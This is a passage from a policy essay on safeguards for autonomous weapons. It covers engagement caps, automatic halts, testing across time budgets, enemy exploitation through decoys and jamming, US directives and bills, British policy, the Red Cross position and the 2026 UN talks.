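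### Caps and automatic halts

A cap on the number or rate of engagements limits the total damage from errors but does not change the error rate. The faulty battery described earlier could fire all 16 of its missiles at friendly aircraft. If a person had to renew its authority after every two engagements, it would fire two and then wait for approval. A rate limit also slows an exchange between opposing systems, giving people time to intervene. But a cap cannot prevent isolated mistakes. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened eleven days apart, so no plausible cap would have stopped them.

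An automatic halt stops a system that behaves abnormally, such as one that labels far more targets than usual. The best-known example is the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010.

Automatic halts are hard to apply to air defence because a real attack is abnormal too. Suppose a monitor halts the system ten times in a year, once for a software fault and nine times for genuine attacks. Nine of those halts would disarm the defence when people needed it. Switching the system to human approval, or to a narrower list of targets, would do less harm than switching it off.

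Someone also has to monitor systems after they enter service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample.

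### Tests that vary the time and the group size

Testing a system at several time limits, such as 1, 2, 5 and 20 seconds, would show how it performs with less time, which a single accuracy figure can't. The results would list false positives and false negatives separately for each time limit and for groups of different sizes. Streaming perception benchmarks already do part of this for civilian detectors by penalising late outputs.

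A commander can learn from such tests when a system is too unreliable to use, and the tests would reveal a flaw shared by a group's members before the group reached the field. They don't prevent errors by themselves, and they are expensive. Four time budgets, three group sizes and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations. Showing a false positive rate below 1 percent takes about 300 non-targets per combination, or about 10,800 trials in total. Simulation is cheaper but leaves out whatever its designers did not think of.

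### What an enemy could do about the safeguards

Opponents of strict safeguards argue that an enemy will exploit such limits. An enemy who knows that a system refers unclear cases to reviewers could send it hundreds of ambiguous decoys. If each takes 20 seconds to review, 500 decoys an hour would occupy nearly three reviewers. An enemy can also stay outside a known attack area or hide until a known time limit passes.

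These drawbacks are real, but keeping the limits secret and varying them would partly address them. An enemy tank that hides for an hour is also out of the fight for that hour. Removing the safeguards would not solve the problem of decoys, because a system that fired at every ambiguous object would waste its ammunition on them.

Jamming is a harder problem because it can make referral and remote shutdown impossible. Designers then have to choose what the system does by default. A drone hunting trucks can turn back when it loses its link, but it will miss its target. Armies at war resist that default because an enemy could defeat the whole force with jammers if every drone turned back. A battery protecting a base may have to keep firing within limits that people set before the link failed.

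A cap on how many targets a system may engage could leave a defender unable to stop a large attack. If 20 missiles arrive and the system may engage only two, more people could die because of the cap than from the errors it prevents. A defence could exempt from the cap any object that two independent sensors both identify as an incoming missile. That protects people in a saturation attack, but only if the sensors work and do not share a flaw.

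### American rules

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already includes several of these measures. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. It also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and new tests after software changes. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against urgent or saturation attacks are exempt from the senior review if they attack only objects.

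The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by late November. In a letter to the defence secretary dated a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

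Other Pentagon documents already put more weight on speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and cites the speed of future warfare as a reason fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The directive's 2023 text still contains the requirement, and *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* described it as current policy in July.

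A September memo on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Its deadlines, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, apply to approving equipment, not to individual shots.

The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, H.R. 9729, would write the second-source requirement into law and make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone could be enough.

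The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that defend against incoming weapons. This makes sense when nobody has time to approve each shot, but Patriot and Aegis would probably be exempt, so the second-source rule would not cover the systems behind the best-documented friendly-fire cases. The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many mistakes they had prevented.

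The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on 16 July, and it appears not to have had a vote by late November. Unfinished bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), which may help a new version, since three of the bill's four sponsors are Democrats. Two Senate bills from June also went to committee. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) concerns human judgement in the use of force, and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) concerns design and safety.

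### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision or limits set beforehand can satisfy this requirement, so a human does not necessarily have to select each target. The British debate is largely about whether limits set beforehand are enough. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to proceed with caution and to define autonomous weapons, but the government declined to adopt a definition.

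The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In 2021 it proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, much like the measures at the start of this section. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a program, so its proposed ban on targeting people goes further than any error rate alone would justify.

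Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text kept human control and judgement as a requirement for complying with the law. It dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the draft.

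The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The text uses "elaborate" because some countries rejected "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The American government had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Newsweek, as cited in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The newsletter also cites a Guardian list that puts Britain among the countries preferring a non-binding agreement.

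The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline but any single country can still block a treaty.

### Numbers for time and error

None of these rules or proposals appears to set a minimum time for a human decision or a maximum error rate for a weapon. The directive requires a senior official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but contains no figures. Requirements for particular weapons may include such numbers, and armed forces would have reason to keep them secret.

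A minimum review time would be easy to check, but it would give false reassurance if the reviewer had no separate evidence, and missile defence often leaves no time for it. A maximum error rate would not by itself limit the share of target labels that are wrong, because that share also depends on how common real targets are where the weapon is used.

A more useful rule would require developers to measure both kinds of error for stated time budgets, places and group sizes, and forbid commanders to use the weapon outside the tested conditions without new approval. The directive comes closest, since it requires realistic tests and a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. It does not require anyone to report how the error rate changes as the time budget shrinks.
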